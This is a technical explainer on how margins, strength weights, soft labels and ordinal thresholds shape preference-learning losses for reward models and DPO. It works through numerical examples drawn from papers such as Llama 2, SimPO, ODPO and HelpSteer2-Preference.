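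The effect of γ also depends on β. The expression inside the loss is zero when a = γ/β, so the ratio sets how far apart the two responses' average log-probabilities should be. Doubling both numbers leaves that point unchanged but makes the loss steeper around it, more like a hinge. The values that Meng and colleagues chose imply very different demands:

| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | Ratio of typical token probabilities, chosen to rejected |
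|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3, base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

The largest ratio γ/β is almost seven times the smallest, so a value tuned for one model can't be relied on for another. Meng and colleagues list the need to tune γ by hand among the method's limitations.

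*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which studies confident false statements by language models, objects to the fixed margin itself because SimPO keeps pushing after the chosen response has become the more probable one, whether or not that response is factually grounded, and so drives the policy towards extreme confidence. The paper describes the push as lasting until the chosen response's lead reaches γ/β, but the push is still half its maximum there and fades only gradually beyond. The no-margin loss also keeps pushing on correctly ranked pairs, so the objection concerns the size of the push and applies most to large values of γ.

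*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares several losses meant to widen the reward gap in separate reward models and reports that the no-margin loss consistently did better.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes a later variant of SimPO that keeps the loss but replaces γ with a separate value for each pair, computed from reward gaps from recent training.

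## The case for margins that vary with preference strength

Annotators can often say how much better one response is than another. For example, they may judge a response much better if it corrects medical advice, but only slightly better if it corrects spelling. Losses with no margin or a fixed margin ignore this information. A varying margin uses it by giving the medical pair a larger m, so that training further widens the gap between its two rewards.

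If 95 of 100 annotators prefer the corrected response in each pair, the gap between the two responses' learned scores settles at 2.94 for both pairs when there is no margin. With a margin of 3 on every vote for the medical pair and 0 on every vote for the spelling pair, the medical gap settles at 5.89 and the spelling gap stays at 2.94. For an ideal policy trained with β = 1, the larger gap multiplies the odds of the safe answer over the dangerous one by about 360 instead of 19.

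A varying margin can also change which response scores higher. Suppose annotators split evenly between responses A and B, but those who choose A call it much better (m = 3) and those who choose B call it only slightly better (m = 0). If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is lowest when σ(3 − d) = σ(d), which gives d = 1.5. Without margins, the two would tie. Even if only 40% of annotators choose A, it still scores about 0.48 higher than B. A developer who wants to win as many votes as possible would reject this result, but one who wants to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike might welcome it.

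### Hand-set margins in Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known varying margin. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and had to choose one. They graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The researchers converted each grade into a margin and tried two scales.

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Odds matching the large margin |
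|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 20 to 1 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

Varying the margin was meant to teach the reward model to score two responses further apart when they differ more. Touvron and colleagues thought accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for improving their chat model, so they had a reason to concentrate training on those pairs.

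For example, three pairs could have margins of 0, 1 and 3 on the large scale, based on the annotators' grades. If the chosen response currently leads by 1 in each pair, the push on each gap is σ(m − 1), where m is the margin.

| Margin m | Push without margins | Push with margins | Share of the total push with margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 53% |

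Each of the three pairs contributes a third of the total without margins. Adding margins raises the share of the pair with the strongest preference to more than half, even though the reward model already ranks all three pairs correctly. The pair with the weakest preference contributes the same amount as before, but its share falls because the total is larger.

The annotators' grades do not determine how large the margins should be. Both scales assume that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "significantly better", and the large scale's margins are three times the small scale's for the same grades. The mix of grades also changed as Llama 2-Chat improved. Annotators more often had to choose between two good responses, so the share of "negligibly better or unsure" grades rose and the share of "significantly better" grades fell. Because the lowest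 grade has a margin of zero on both scales, the no-margin loss applied to a growing share of the new pairs.

### Margins from the scores of reward models

Most datasets have no strength labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated strength from Anthropic's comparisons, using only the record of which response won. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and calculated the reward gap that each model gave to each pair. The average became the pair's margin for training a new reward model:

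m = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10.

In one pair, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one offers the address. The average gap was 9.16, about three times the largest margin in Llama 2. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the margin after the logarithm, where it would not affect the gradient, but the text describes an ordinary margin.)

For about a quarter of the pairs, the average gap was below zero, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label. Using the average directly as the margin m makes m negative for these pairs. One pair about studying for a test had an average of −5.86. If the new model scores its two responses equally, the push is 0.003, compared with 0.50 with no margin, so the label has almost no effect. The margin therefore also reduces the influence of labels that look wrong.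 Wang and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy, reversing such labels.

As a check on this measure, GPT-4 labeled a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, 54.4% of pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. The average gap is therefore a good guide to whether judges agree, but agreement is not the same as preference strength. The ten models were trained only on which response won, so averaging their scores cannot add information about strength that the data lacked. Averaging can only reduce the random variation between training runs and increase the weight the new model gives to differences that ordinary training has already found.

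Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, began with a method close to Llama 2's. They had GPT-4 grade, on a four-level scale, how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one, and used the grades as margins. GPT-4's grades were well spread across the scale, but the gaps between the reward model's scores for the two responses clustered around zero. They took this as a sign that the reward model did not separate good responses from bad ones clearly enough.

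Their main method needs no grades. For each batch of 128 pairs, it computes the average current reward gap, μ. Pairs with a gap below μ receive a margin of μ, and the other pairs receive none. If μ is 1, a pair with a gap of 0 gets a push of 0.73 instead of 0.50, while a pair with a gap of 3 keeps its push of 0.05. The push drops abruptly from 0.50 for a gap just below 1 to 0.27 for a gap of exactly 1.

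This margin changes from batch to batch, but within a batch it is the same for every pair below the average. A pair can be below the average because the reward model has not yet learned an important difference, or because the two responses are almost equally good. Qin and colleagues' rule treats both cases alike, so it helps pairs below the average without identifying which of them reflect strong preferences.

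### An offset in DPO

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add a varying margin to DPO and call the result ODPO. The margin, which they call an offset, is

m = α · f( score of chosen − score of rejected ),

where f is an increasing function and α sets the overall size. The scores can come from people or from an automatic classifier. In their main experiments, f is the logarithm and α is 1.

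People had rated the quality of summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale. A one-point difference gives a margin of log 1 = 0, and the largest possible difference, six points, gives log 6 = 1.79. The researchers trained with β = 0.5, so Δ reaches 1.79 only when the policy's odds of writing the better summary rather than the worse one are 36 times the reference model's.

The logarithm has a different effect when the score differences are small. To train a policy to write positive movie reviews, Amini and colleagues scored each review with a sentiment classifier. Positive reviews scored 1 plus the classifier's confidence, and negative reviews scored 1 minus it. A positive and a negative review differ by between 1 and 2 points, so their margin is between 0 and 0.69. Two positive reviews differ by at most 0.5, so their margin is −0.69 or lower. If they score 1.95 and 1.90, the margin is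 about −3, and the push at the start of training is 0.05 instead of 0.50. In this experiment, the margin mainly reduced training on nearly equal pairs and did little to increase it on clear ones.

Amini and colleagues also give the loss a probabilistic interpretation. They add independent random noise to the two responses' rewards, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve. The difference between two such noise terms follows the logistic distribution. The chosen response's noisy reward is therefore higher with probability σ(Δ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, and it is higher by more than m with probability

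σ(Δ − m).

If the noisy rewards represent an annotator's impressions, training without a margin maximizes the probability that the chosen response seemed better, and training with a margin m maximizes the probability that it seemed better by more than m.

This is the formula from Rao and Kupper's model of ties, with m as the threshold. Varying margins set a different threshold for each pair, which makes sense because an annotator who chooses "much better" is reporting a large perceived difference. The interpretation works less well for negative margins. With m = −3 and equal rewards, each response has a 95% chance of meeting the condition, which is possible only because both can meet it at once. Negative margins also lose the connection to softmax margin, an older method that adds a penalty for mistakes to the loss, because that method requires the penalty to be zero or more.

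### Margins based on difficulty or confidence

Two methods from 2025 base the margin on the reward model's state rather than on strength labels, and they adjust it in opposite directions.

In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) give larger margins to hard pairs, in which the two responses are similar in meaning and get similar scores from the reward model. They argue that the no-margin loss lets a model overfit easy pairs while it still does poorly on hard ones. When the gap is smaller than the margin, the push is always above 0.5, so a large margin keeps training focused on a hard pair for longer.

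Their method uses optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to match two collections. Here the collections are the chosen and the rejected responses in a batch. Matching chosen response i with rejected response j costs

C_ij = γ · S_ij + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(r_i − r_j)),

where S_ij is the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two texts, r_i and r_j are their scores, and γ balances the two parts. With γ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores give a cost of 0.70. A similarity of 0.3 and a lead of 3 give a cost of 0.17. An algorithm then finds weights T_ij that keep the total cost low while spreading the matches over the batch, and the margin for pair i is

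m_i = Σ_j T_ij · C_ij.

The sum includes all rejected responses in the batch, even those written for other prompts. This makes the margin hard to interpret, because scores are comparable only within a prompt. Adding the same amount to all scores for one prompt can change the margins, although it does not make any pair harder or easier. The algorithm also favors low-cost matches, so a pair's own rejected response may contribute little to the pair's margin.

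Difficulty is a poor substitute for preference strength. Given two nearly identical responses, Llama 2's annotators would probably rate one "negligibly better" than the other, which gives a margin of 0, while Li and colleagues designed their method to give such pairs the largest margins. The two approaches agree when nearly identical responses differ in an important way, such as in the dose of a medicine.

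Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, instead give larger margins to pairs on which the model is confident. They train reward models to judge how well a chatbot plays a fictional character, a task for which expert labels are expensive. The reward model keeps the part of the network that predicts text, and the margin, which they call the act-adaptive margin, compares how well it predicts the two responses:

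m = L(rejected) − L(chosen),

where L is the usual language-modeling loss, the negative log-probability of the text. If the model gives the chosen response 7.4 times the probability of the rejected one, m is 2. If it gives the rejected response the higher probability, m is negative and the push falls. The researchers assume that a model that would write the better line itself also understands the character well enough to judge it. They add the language-modeling loss to the training objective so that the model does not lose this ability.

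The margin needs no strength labels or extra reward models, but it can reflect length instead of quality. The printed formula sums the losses of all tokens, and every additional token makes a text less probable. If the chosen response has 20 more tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, those tokens lower the margin by about 14. The pair would then have almost no effect on training, however much better the longer response was. Averaging over tokens, as SimPO does, would reduce this problem. The margin can also misjudge strength because a model can assign high confidence to a trivial preference.

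### Comparing two preferences

Chittepu and colleagues collect information about preference strength without asking annotators for a grade. They avoid grades because two annotators who agree on the better response may still use a rating scale differently. Instead, an annotator sees two preference pairs, which may have different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. The researchers call this a preference over preferences and take the idea from MACBETH, a 1994 decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale from judgments about differences.

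Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and C to D, and judges the first preference to be stronger. Then A should lead B by more than C leads D. Writing Δ_s for the reward gap of the stronger pair and Δ_w for that of the weaker pair, the loss is

−log σ(Δ_s − Δ_w).

The weaker pair's current reward gap, Δ_w, serves as the margin for the stronger pair's gap, Δ_s. If Δ_s is 0.5 and Δ_w is 1.5, the stronger pair has the smaller gap when it should have the larger one, and the push to widen it is 0.73. If Δ_s rises to 2.5 while Δ_w stays at 1.5, the push falls to 0.27. This margin can take any value, whereas each of Llama 2's scales allows only four.

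The loss falls just as fast when Δ_w shrinks as when Δ_s grows. If training followed the full gradient, it would push the weaker gap in the example down with the same force of 0.73, possibly until the model preferred D to C, although the annotator preferred C. Chittepu and colleagues therefore stop the gradient through the margin, treating Δ_w as a constant, so that training pushes only the stronger pair apart.

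The margin can still grow when its gradient is stopped, because a pair that is the stronger one in one comparison can be the weaker one in another. Widening that pair's gap then raises the margin for the next pair, with no natural upper limit. When Chittepu and colleagues applied the loss to DPO, they found that unbounded margins made the gradients unstable and could make the loss explode. They fixed this by clipping the margin between 0 and a chosen maximum. They also compute the margin with a slowly changing average of the policy's weights, so it does not jump between training steps.

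Clipping the margin at 0 also matters when the model ranks the weaker pair the wrong way round. If that pair's gap is −2, using it as the margin would reduce the push on a tied stronger pair from 0.50 to 0.12, whereas clipping keeps the push at 0.50.

The method does not need many comparisons. A thousand preference pairs allow 499,500 comparisons, but the researchers normally use only two per pair, or 2,000. How they select these comparisons affects training, because each comparison trains the model on only the stronger pair. With random selection, the strongest preference in the dataset is the stronger one in all of its comparisons, while a preference of median strength is the stronger one in about half. The model therefore trains more often on strong preferences, which also get larger margins. The researchers can instead make every pair the stronger one equally often, but annotators must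 then keep judging comparisons until they find enough weaker partners for each pair. In the experiments, the comparisons came from existing scores or from a language model, so the researchers did not test how well people make these judgments.

### Margins as floors

Chittepu and colleagues describe the weaker pair's gap as a lower bound for the stronger pair's gap, and deliberately do not train the stronger gap towards a specific value. The other losses described above also use m as a soft floor. They keep pushing a gap wider after it reaches its margin, whereas IPO's squared error would pull a gap that exceeds its target back down.

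A small margin does not keep the gap between two rewards small. For example, an annotator who chooses Llama 2's grade "negligibly better or unsure" may have no real preference, but the loss treats the choice as a certain win. When the two responses have equal rewards, the loss still widens the gap with the usual gradient magnitude of 0.50.

Suppose three pairs have margins of 0, 1 and 3. Each pair's gap Δ starts at 0, can change independently of the others, and grows at a rate equal to its push. After a training time t, the gap for a pair with margin m satisfies Δ + e^(Δ − m) = t + e^(−m).

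| Training time t | Gap with m = 0 | Gap with m = 1 | Gap with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 3.00 | 4.68 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 5.55 | 7.53 |

The pair with a margin of 0 ends with a gap of 4.57, far larger than any of the three margins. After long training, the gaps differ by about the same amounts as the margins, but they are not proportional to the margins. The strongest preference has three times the margin of the middle one, but at t = 100 its gap is only 1.36 times as large. In real training, shared weights and conflicting labels also limit the gaps.

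Amini and colleagues' probabilistic interpretation explains why the margin loss does not cap the reward gap for weak preferences. The loss uses the probability that the chosen response seemed better by more than m, which sets only a lower limit on the perceived lead. But an annotator who chooses "slightly better" when "much better" was available also indicates an upper limit. If "slightly better" means a perceived lead between 1 and 2, its probability is σ(Δ − 1) − σ(Δ − 2), which is highest at a gap Δ of 1.5 and falls on both sides. A loss based on this probability would push larger gaps back down.

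A floor can still be the better choice when the labels are coarse. Annotators might choose "significantly better" both for a response that corrects a slightly wrong vitamin dose and for one that corrects a fatal overdose. A target of 3 would pull both reward gaps towards 3, whereas a floor of 3 lets the reward model learn from other pairs that the overdose is worse.

Touvron and colleagues found that their varying margins pushed the reward model's scores towards extremes, splitting the test responses into two groups, and that larger margins made the split more pronounced. They warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards and recommended more work on calibrating the scores.

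## The case for using preference strength without a margin

A developer can agree that "much better" should count for more than "slightly better" and still object to turning the difference into a margin. The label could instead set the pair's weight in training, the probability the model should assign to the annotator's choice, or the range in which the reward gap should fall.

### High losses on correct predictions

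*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a margin gives correct predictions too high a loss. Its annotators called the preferred response slightly better, better or much better, recorded as strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose they call a response much better and the reward model already scores it 3 higher than the other. The loss is 0.049 without a margin, but a margin of 3 raises it to 0.693, the no-margin loss for a tie. If the model scores the preferred response only 1 higher, the margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13. The paper warns that losses this high could move the model away from predictions it already gets right.

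A defender of margins would answer that the push is intended, because a lead of only 1 is small for a "much better" response. However high the loss, the push always widens this pair's gap, so the margin can't reverse the pair's ranking. It can do harm only through the model weights, which all pairs share.

The size of that risk depends on how much of the push goes to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues calculate the loss for gaps of 3, 1, −1 and −3, each with strengths of 1 and 3. Converting these eight losses to pushes shows that correctly ranked pairs receive 16% of the total push without a margin and 34% with one. Whether the larger share is wasted depends on whether the developer uses the scores to train a policy or only to pick the best of several responses.

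### Giving strong pairs more weight

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues propose moving m outside the logarithm:

−m · log σ(Δ).

This strength-weighted loss is called scaled Bradley-Terry. It counts a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the dataset. If the model correctly scores the preferred response higher by 3, the pair's push is 0.14, compared with 0.50 under a margin of 3. If the model misranks the pair by 3, the push is 2.86, whereas with a margin it cannot exceed 1, however large the margin is. In the eight cases above, correctly ranked pairs receive 16% of the total push, the same share as without a margin.

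For a single pair, a weight changes how fast the gap grows but not the value at which it settles. If 75 of 100 annotators prefer response A and all their votes carry a weight of 3, the upward and downward pushes on the gap both triple, so the optimal gap remains 1.10. If the pair has only one label, the gap has no finite optimum with or without the weight. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation of gaps over time, tripling the weight is equivalent to training three times as long. At t = 100, a pair with a weight of 3 has a gap of 5.69, compared with 4.57 for a weight of 1 and 7.53 for a margin of 3.

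When the reward gap Δ is large and in the correct direction, a weight m behaves much like a small margin. The gradient is then close to m · e^(−Δ), which equals e^(−(Δ − log m)), so a weight of 3 acts like a margin of log 3, or 1.10. The two differ on misranked pairs, where the weight still triples the gradient but the margin increases it by much less.

Weights affect what the model learns when labels conflict. If half the annotators call A much better, the other half call B slightly better, and a "much better" label has three times the weight of a "slightly better" one, the weighted loss is lowest when A scores log 3 = 1.10 higher than B. Weights have the same effect across pairs that share a feature. If annotators find the longer answer slightly better in 60 pairs and the shorter answer much better in 40, and the answers differ only in length, a model trained with the unweighted loss scores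 the longer answers 0.41 higher, while one trained with the weighted loss scores the shorter answers 0.69 higher.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also expect weights to make training less sensitive to labeling errors, because annotators make more mistakes when the difference is slight. If 20 of 100 "slightly better" labels and 5 of 100 "much better" labels are wrong, errors make up 12.5% of the labels but only about 9% of the total weight when "much better" labels get triple weight. Weighting doesn't help if annotators are often wrong about strong preferences, since those errors get triple weight too. The weighted loss also scored higher than the margin loss in the researchers' main test on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better response in 2,985 pairs.

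The weights still need numerical values, though only their ratios matter, because doubling all of them is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask whether a strong preference should contribute two or three times the gradient of a weak one. The labels don't determine this ratio.

### Soft labels

The no-margin loss treats every choice as a certain win. A soft label replaces that certainty with a target probability p below 1:

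−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ).

This is the earlier formula for repeated votes, except that the developer assigns p instead of calculating it from vote counts. The push is p − σ(Δ), which is zero when the gap Δ equals log(p / (1 − p)) and negative above that, so training shrinks larger gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues give the following example targets for four grades.

| Grade | Target probability | Best gap |
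|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Soft labels answer the objection about high losses on correct predictions, since a "significantly better" pair with a lead of 3 gets a push of almost exactly zero. Unlike a small margin, they also limit the lead for weak preferences. A "negligibly better" pair with the same lead gets a push of −0.30, which reduces the lead.

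Afsharrad and colleagues credit this use of graded labels to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024). *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's next models, for which the company again trained the reward model on a preference loss and added grades of single responses as regularization, to limit overfitting.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, calculate the target from a numerical difference in quality, q, between the two responses:

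p = σ(γ · q).

The best gap is exactly γ · q, where γ sets the scale, so doubling the difference in quality doubles the gap. Despite its name, the method subtracts no margin. Kim and colleagues argue that a target of 1 misrepresents a slight preference and encourages overfitting, because only an infinite gap can reach it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO for three passes through the data, and in the third pass its reward gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply while its answers got worse. With soft labels, the gaps stayed moderate and the answers improved.

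The method also did better than hard labels in separate reward models. The average RewardBench score rose from 63.6 to 65.7 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 73.3 to 74.6 for one with 7 billion, although the larger model's reasoning score fell from 70.2 to 64.1. When the reward models chose the best of several answers, quality peaked at 64 candidates with hard labels but was still rising at 256 with soft labels. Kim and colleagues compared their method with ordinary losses, with IPO and with smoothing every label by the same amount. None of these uses a varying margin, so the results support using preference strength but don't show that soft labels do it better than margins.

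Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who estimated preference strength from ten reward models, tried both soft labels and a margin. They found that soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help the reward model tell similar responses apart, while a margin helped slightly, so they applied the margin to all their data. Soft labels did reduce how much the model learned from ambiguous and incorrect preferences. This fits the formula, since a target near 0.5 trains the model to score two responses almost equally.

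### Strength as an agreement rate

A soft label based on preference strength treats that strength as an agreement rate. In the earlier milk example, almost everyone chooses the cheaper bottle, but a target of 0.75 trains the reward model to predict that a quarter of buyers would choose the more expensive one. The resulting reward gap may be a sensible measure of how much the choice matters, but it no longer predicts how often people would choose each bottle.

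If annotators disagree, the soft label counts their disagreement twice. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer response A, the other 25 prefer B, and all call their choice slightly better. With a target of 0.75 for each annotator's choice, the average target for A is 0.75 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.625. The reward gap that minimizes the loss is then 0.51, less than half the gap of 1.10 from hard labels.

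Kim and colleagues tuned γ to improve validation accuracy, so their targets are not measured agreement rates either. For policies trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10, they set γ to 2.2 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the larger models. For reward models they used 0.5. A one-point difference in rating therefore gives a target of 0.90, 0.75 or 0.62, depending on the model being trained, even though the responses and ratings are the same.

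They also used Reddit comments, with the difference in net votes as q. In one pair, the comments had scores of 142 and 140. An ordinary DPO policy gave the first comment a 96% chance of being better, while the policy trained with soft labels gave it 69%. The vote difference works less well as a measure when it is large. In the top quarter of the dataset, comments differed by between 27 and 43,000 votes. With γ = 0.3, a difference of 27 already gives a target of 0.9997, so the soft labels in that quarter are practically hard ones.

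Even so, the probabilities can become more accurate in practice. Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy predicted outcomes in several older preference datasets with much less calibration error than the DPO policy. Part of that improvement could come from less extreme gaps, so the result does not show that the chosen targets match real agreement rates.

### Learning the boundaries between grades

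Afsharrad and colleagues object to margins, weights and soft labels. They argue that none of these comes from a model of how people choose a grade, and that developers must set their numbers by hand and reset them when the grading scale changes. They instead propose ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings.

The method cuts the line of possible reward gaps into intervals, one for each label. An annotator perceives the true gap plus some random error and reports the interval in which the perceived gap falls. With three grades in each direction and a label for "about equal", there are seven intervals and six thresholds between them. If the thresholds are symmetric around zero, training has to learn only three, written ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃. Each label then has a probability:

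- much better: σ(Δ − ζ₃)
- better: σ(Δ − ζ₂) − σ(Δ − ζ₃)
- slightly better: σ(Δ − ζ₁) − σ(Δ − ζ₂)
- about equal: σ(Δ + ζ₁) − σ(Δ − ζ₁)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's. Annotators call that response much better 12% of the time, better 26%, slightly better 24% and about equal 20%, and they prefer the other response the remaining 18% of the time. These probabilities add up to 1, unlike those in a margin loss. With only one threshold, the model is Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

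For "much better", the loss is −log σ(Δ − ζ₃), which is the varying-margin loss with a learned margin. The statistical model therefore supports a margin for the strongest grade, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' objection applies here too. If ζ₃ is 3, a "much better" pair with a lead of 3 still has a push of 0.50.

The lower grades have an upper limit as well. For "slightly better", the push is

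σ(ζ₁ − Δ) − σ(Δ − ζ₂).

The first term pushes the gap up, as a margin of ζ₁ does, and the second pulls the gap down as the gap approaches and passes ζ₂. With ζ₁ = 0.5 and ζ₂ = 1.5, the two terms cancel at a gap of 1.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which comes from research on margins in classifiers and does not assign probabilities to labels. It adds a penalty for every threshold. For a label whose interval begins at ζ_z, the loss is

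Σ −log σ(Δ − ζ_l) over all thresholds up to ζ_z, plus Σ −log σ(ζ_l − Δ) over all thresholds above it.

(The formula printed in the paper would treat "slightly better" as "about equal", which contradicts the paper's own likelihood.) Under the all-threshold loss, a prediction on the wrong side of several thresholds incurs several penalties, so larger mistakes are penalized more. With the same thresholds as before, a "much better" pair that the model misranks by 1 has a push of 3.84, and a "slightly better" pair has a push of 1.84. Under the likelihood, the pushes are 0.98 and 0.74. The all-threshold loss thus combines intervals with something close to a strength weight, although the likelihood with symmetric thresholds did better in most of the researchers' tests.

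### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If the thresholds can move freely, training may never converge. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 2, and a pair with that label has a gap of 1.5. The model gives that label a probability of only 0.24, because random error often moves the perceived gap into a neighboring interval. Multiplying all scores and thresholds by 10 puts the gap at 15, between thresholds of 10 and 20. The random error stays the same size, so it rarely moves the perceived gap out of the wider interval, and the probability rises to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair lies in its correct interval, scaling up in this way always lowers the loss and no finite solution is best.

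Labels that the model cannot fit counteract this scaling, because it increases their losses. But a large network can fit many labels if it sees them repeatedly, and Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data. Without a penalty, the thresholds and scores kept growing, so the researchers added λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. With λ at 0.1 or 1, the thresholds settled.

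The penalty weakens the claim that all parameters come from the data. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 5 and varied by model and dataset, so the developer still has to choose one number, though no longer one for each grade. The choice of λ also affects the scale of the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues report that when their symmetric model ranks a RewardBench pair wrongly, the worse response leads by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for a model trained on the no-margin loss. They take this as evidence of better calibration, but some of the reduction may come from the penalty shrinking all the scores, which would also reduce the leads on correctly ranked pairs. Comparing the same model's leads on wrongly and correctly ranked pairs would separate the two effects.

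The symmetry of the thresholds is easier to defend. Every comparison that praises one response criticizes the other, so separate thresholds for the two directions wouldn't be justified by people praising and criticizing with different strength, as Afsharrad and colleagues suggest they may. Swapping the order of the responses turns one label into its opposite, so if the order is random, only a position bias can make the thresholds asymmetric. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a small tilt of this kind in their data, where annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

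Ordinal regression also assumes that all annotators share the same thresholds. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, accuracy hardly changed, because the learned thresholds adjusted to the shift. Shared thresholds cannot adjust to differences between annotators in the same way, which is why Chittepu and colleagues avoided grades. The thresholds also let the reward model predict which grade an annotator will give.

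### Grading responses one at a time

Developers can also get preference strength from ratings of single responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained some reward models to predict a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 by minimizing the squared error. The reward gap is the difference between two predicted ratings, so it is measured in rating points. These ratings are coarse, however. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

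*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings instead of a single score. The probability that the chosen response wins is

Σ_s P(chosen has rating s) · P(rejected has a rating below s).

Suppose a model uses three ratings and, from lowest to highest, gives them probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for the chosen response and 50%, 30% and 20% for the rejected one. The chosen response wins with probability 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.55. Equal ratings do not count as a win, so training has to move the two distributions apart by at least one rating. The ends of the scale limit the gap, but training on preference labels alone still pushes the chosen response towards the top and the rejected one towards the bottom, even when the preference is weak. The researchers therefore label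 some responses as good, normal or bad and train the model to keep each distribution within the matching part of the scale. A good and a bad response then end up far apart, while two good responses can differ only within the upper part.

### What each loss does with a strong and a weak preference

The table compares the losses that act on the reward gap, for a "much better" and a "slightly better" pair. The thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, as above, all the floors are soft, and the quality differences for margin matching are 6 points and 1 point. The last two columns show the push when the chosen response already leads by 3, where a negative number means the push narrows the gap.

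| Loss | Much better | Slightly better | Push, much better | Push, slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | No floor or target | No floor or target | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | Floor of 1 | Floor of 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Varying margin of 3 or 1 | Floor of 3 | Floor of 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Strength weight of 3 or 1 | Weight of 3 | Weight of 1 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | Target of 2.94 | Target of 1.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
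| Margin matching, γ = 0.5 | Target of 3 | Target of 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Ordinal likelihood | Floor of 3 | Interval from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.50 | −0.74 |
| All-threshold loss | Floor of 3 | Interval from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.80 | −1.20 |

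## What is lost when every preference is treated alike

Margins, strength weights and soft labels all need some measure of preference strength, usually grades or ratings that cost money to collect. A developer could do without these ratings if a reward model learned the strength of each preference from wins and losses alone, but it may fail to for two reasons. When annotators are unanimous, their votes are the same whether a fault is trivial or grave. And when each pair has only one label, a flexible model can keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores for reasons unrelated to how much the difference matters.

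### What votes record

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what preference information a set of comparisons contains, without assuming that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. That information is, for each pair of responses, the probability that people prefer one to the other. They prove that the no-margin loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are as close to the real ones as its scores allow. Preference strength can therefore affect the best gap between two responses' scores only by changing how people vote.

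A special case makes this concrete. Suppose that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, such as a strong language model and a weak one. The best score for a response y is then

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) ),

where p₊ is the response's probability among the chosen responses and p₋ its probability among the rejected ones. A response that is nine times as common among the chosen ones scores log 9 = 2.20, whether the weak model tends to misspell words or to give dangerous advice.

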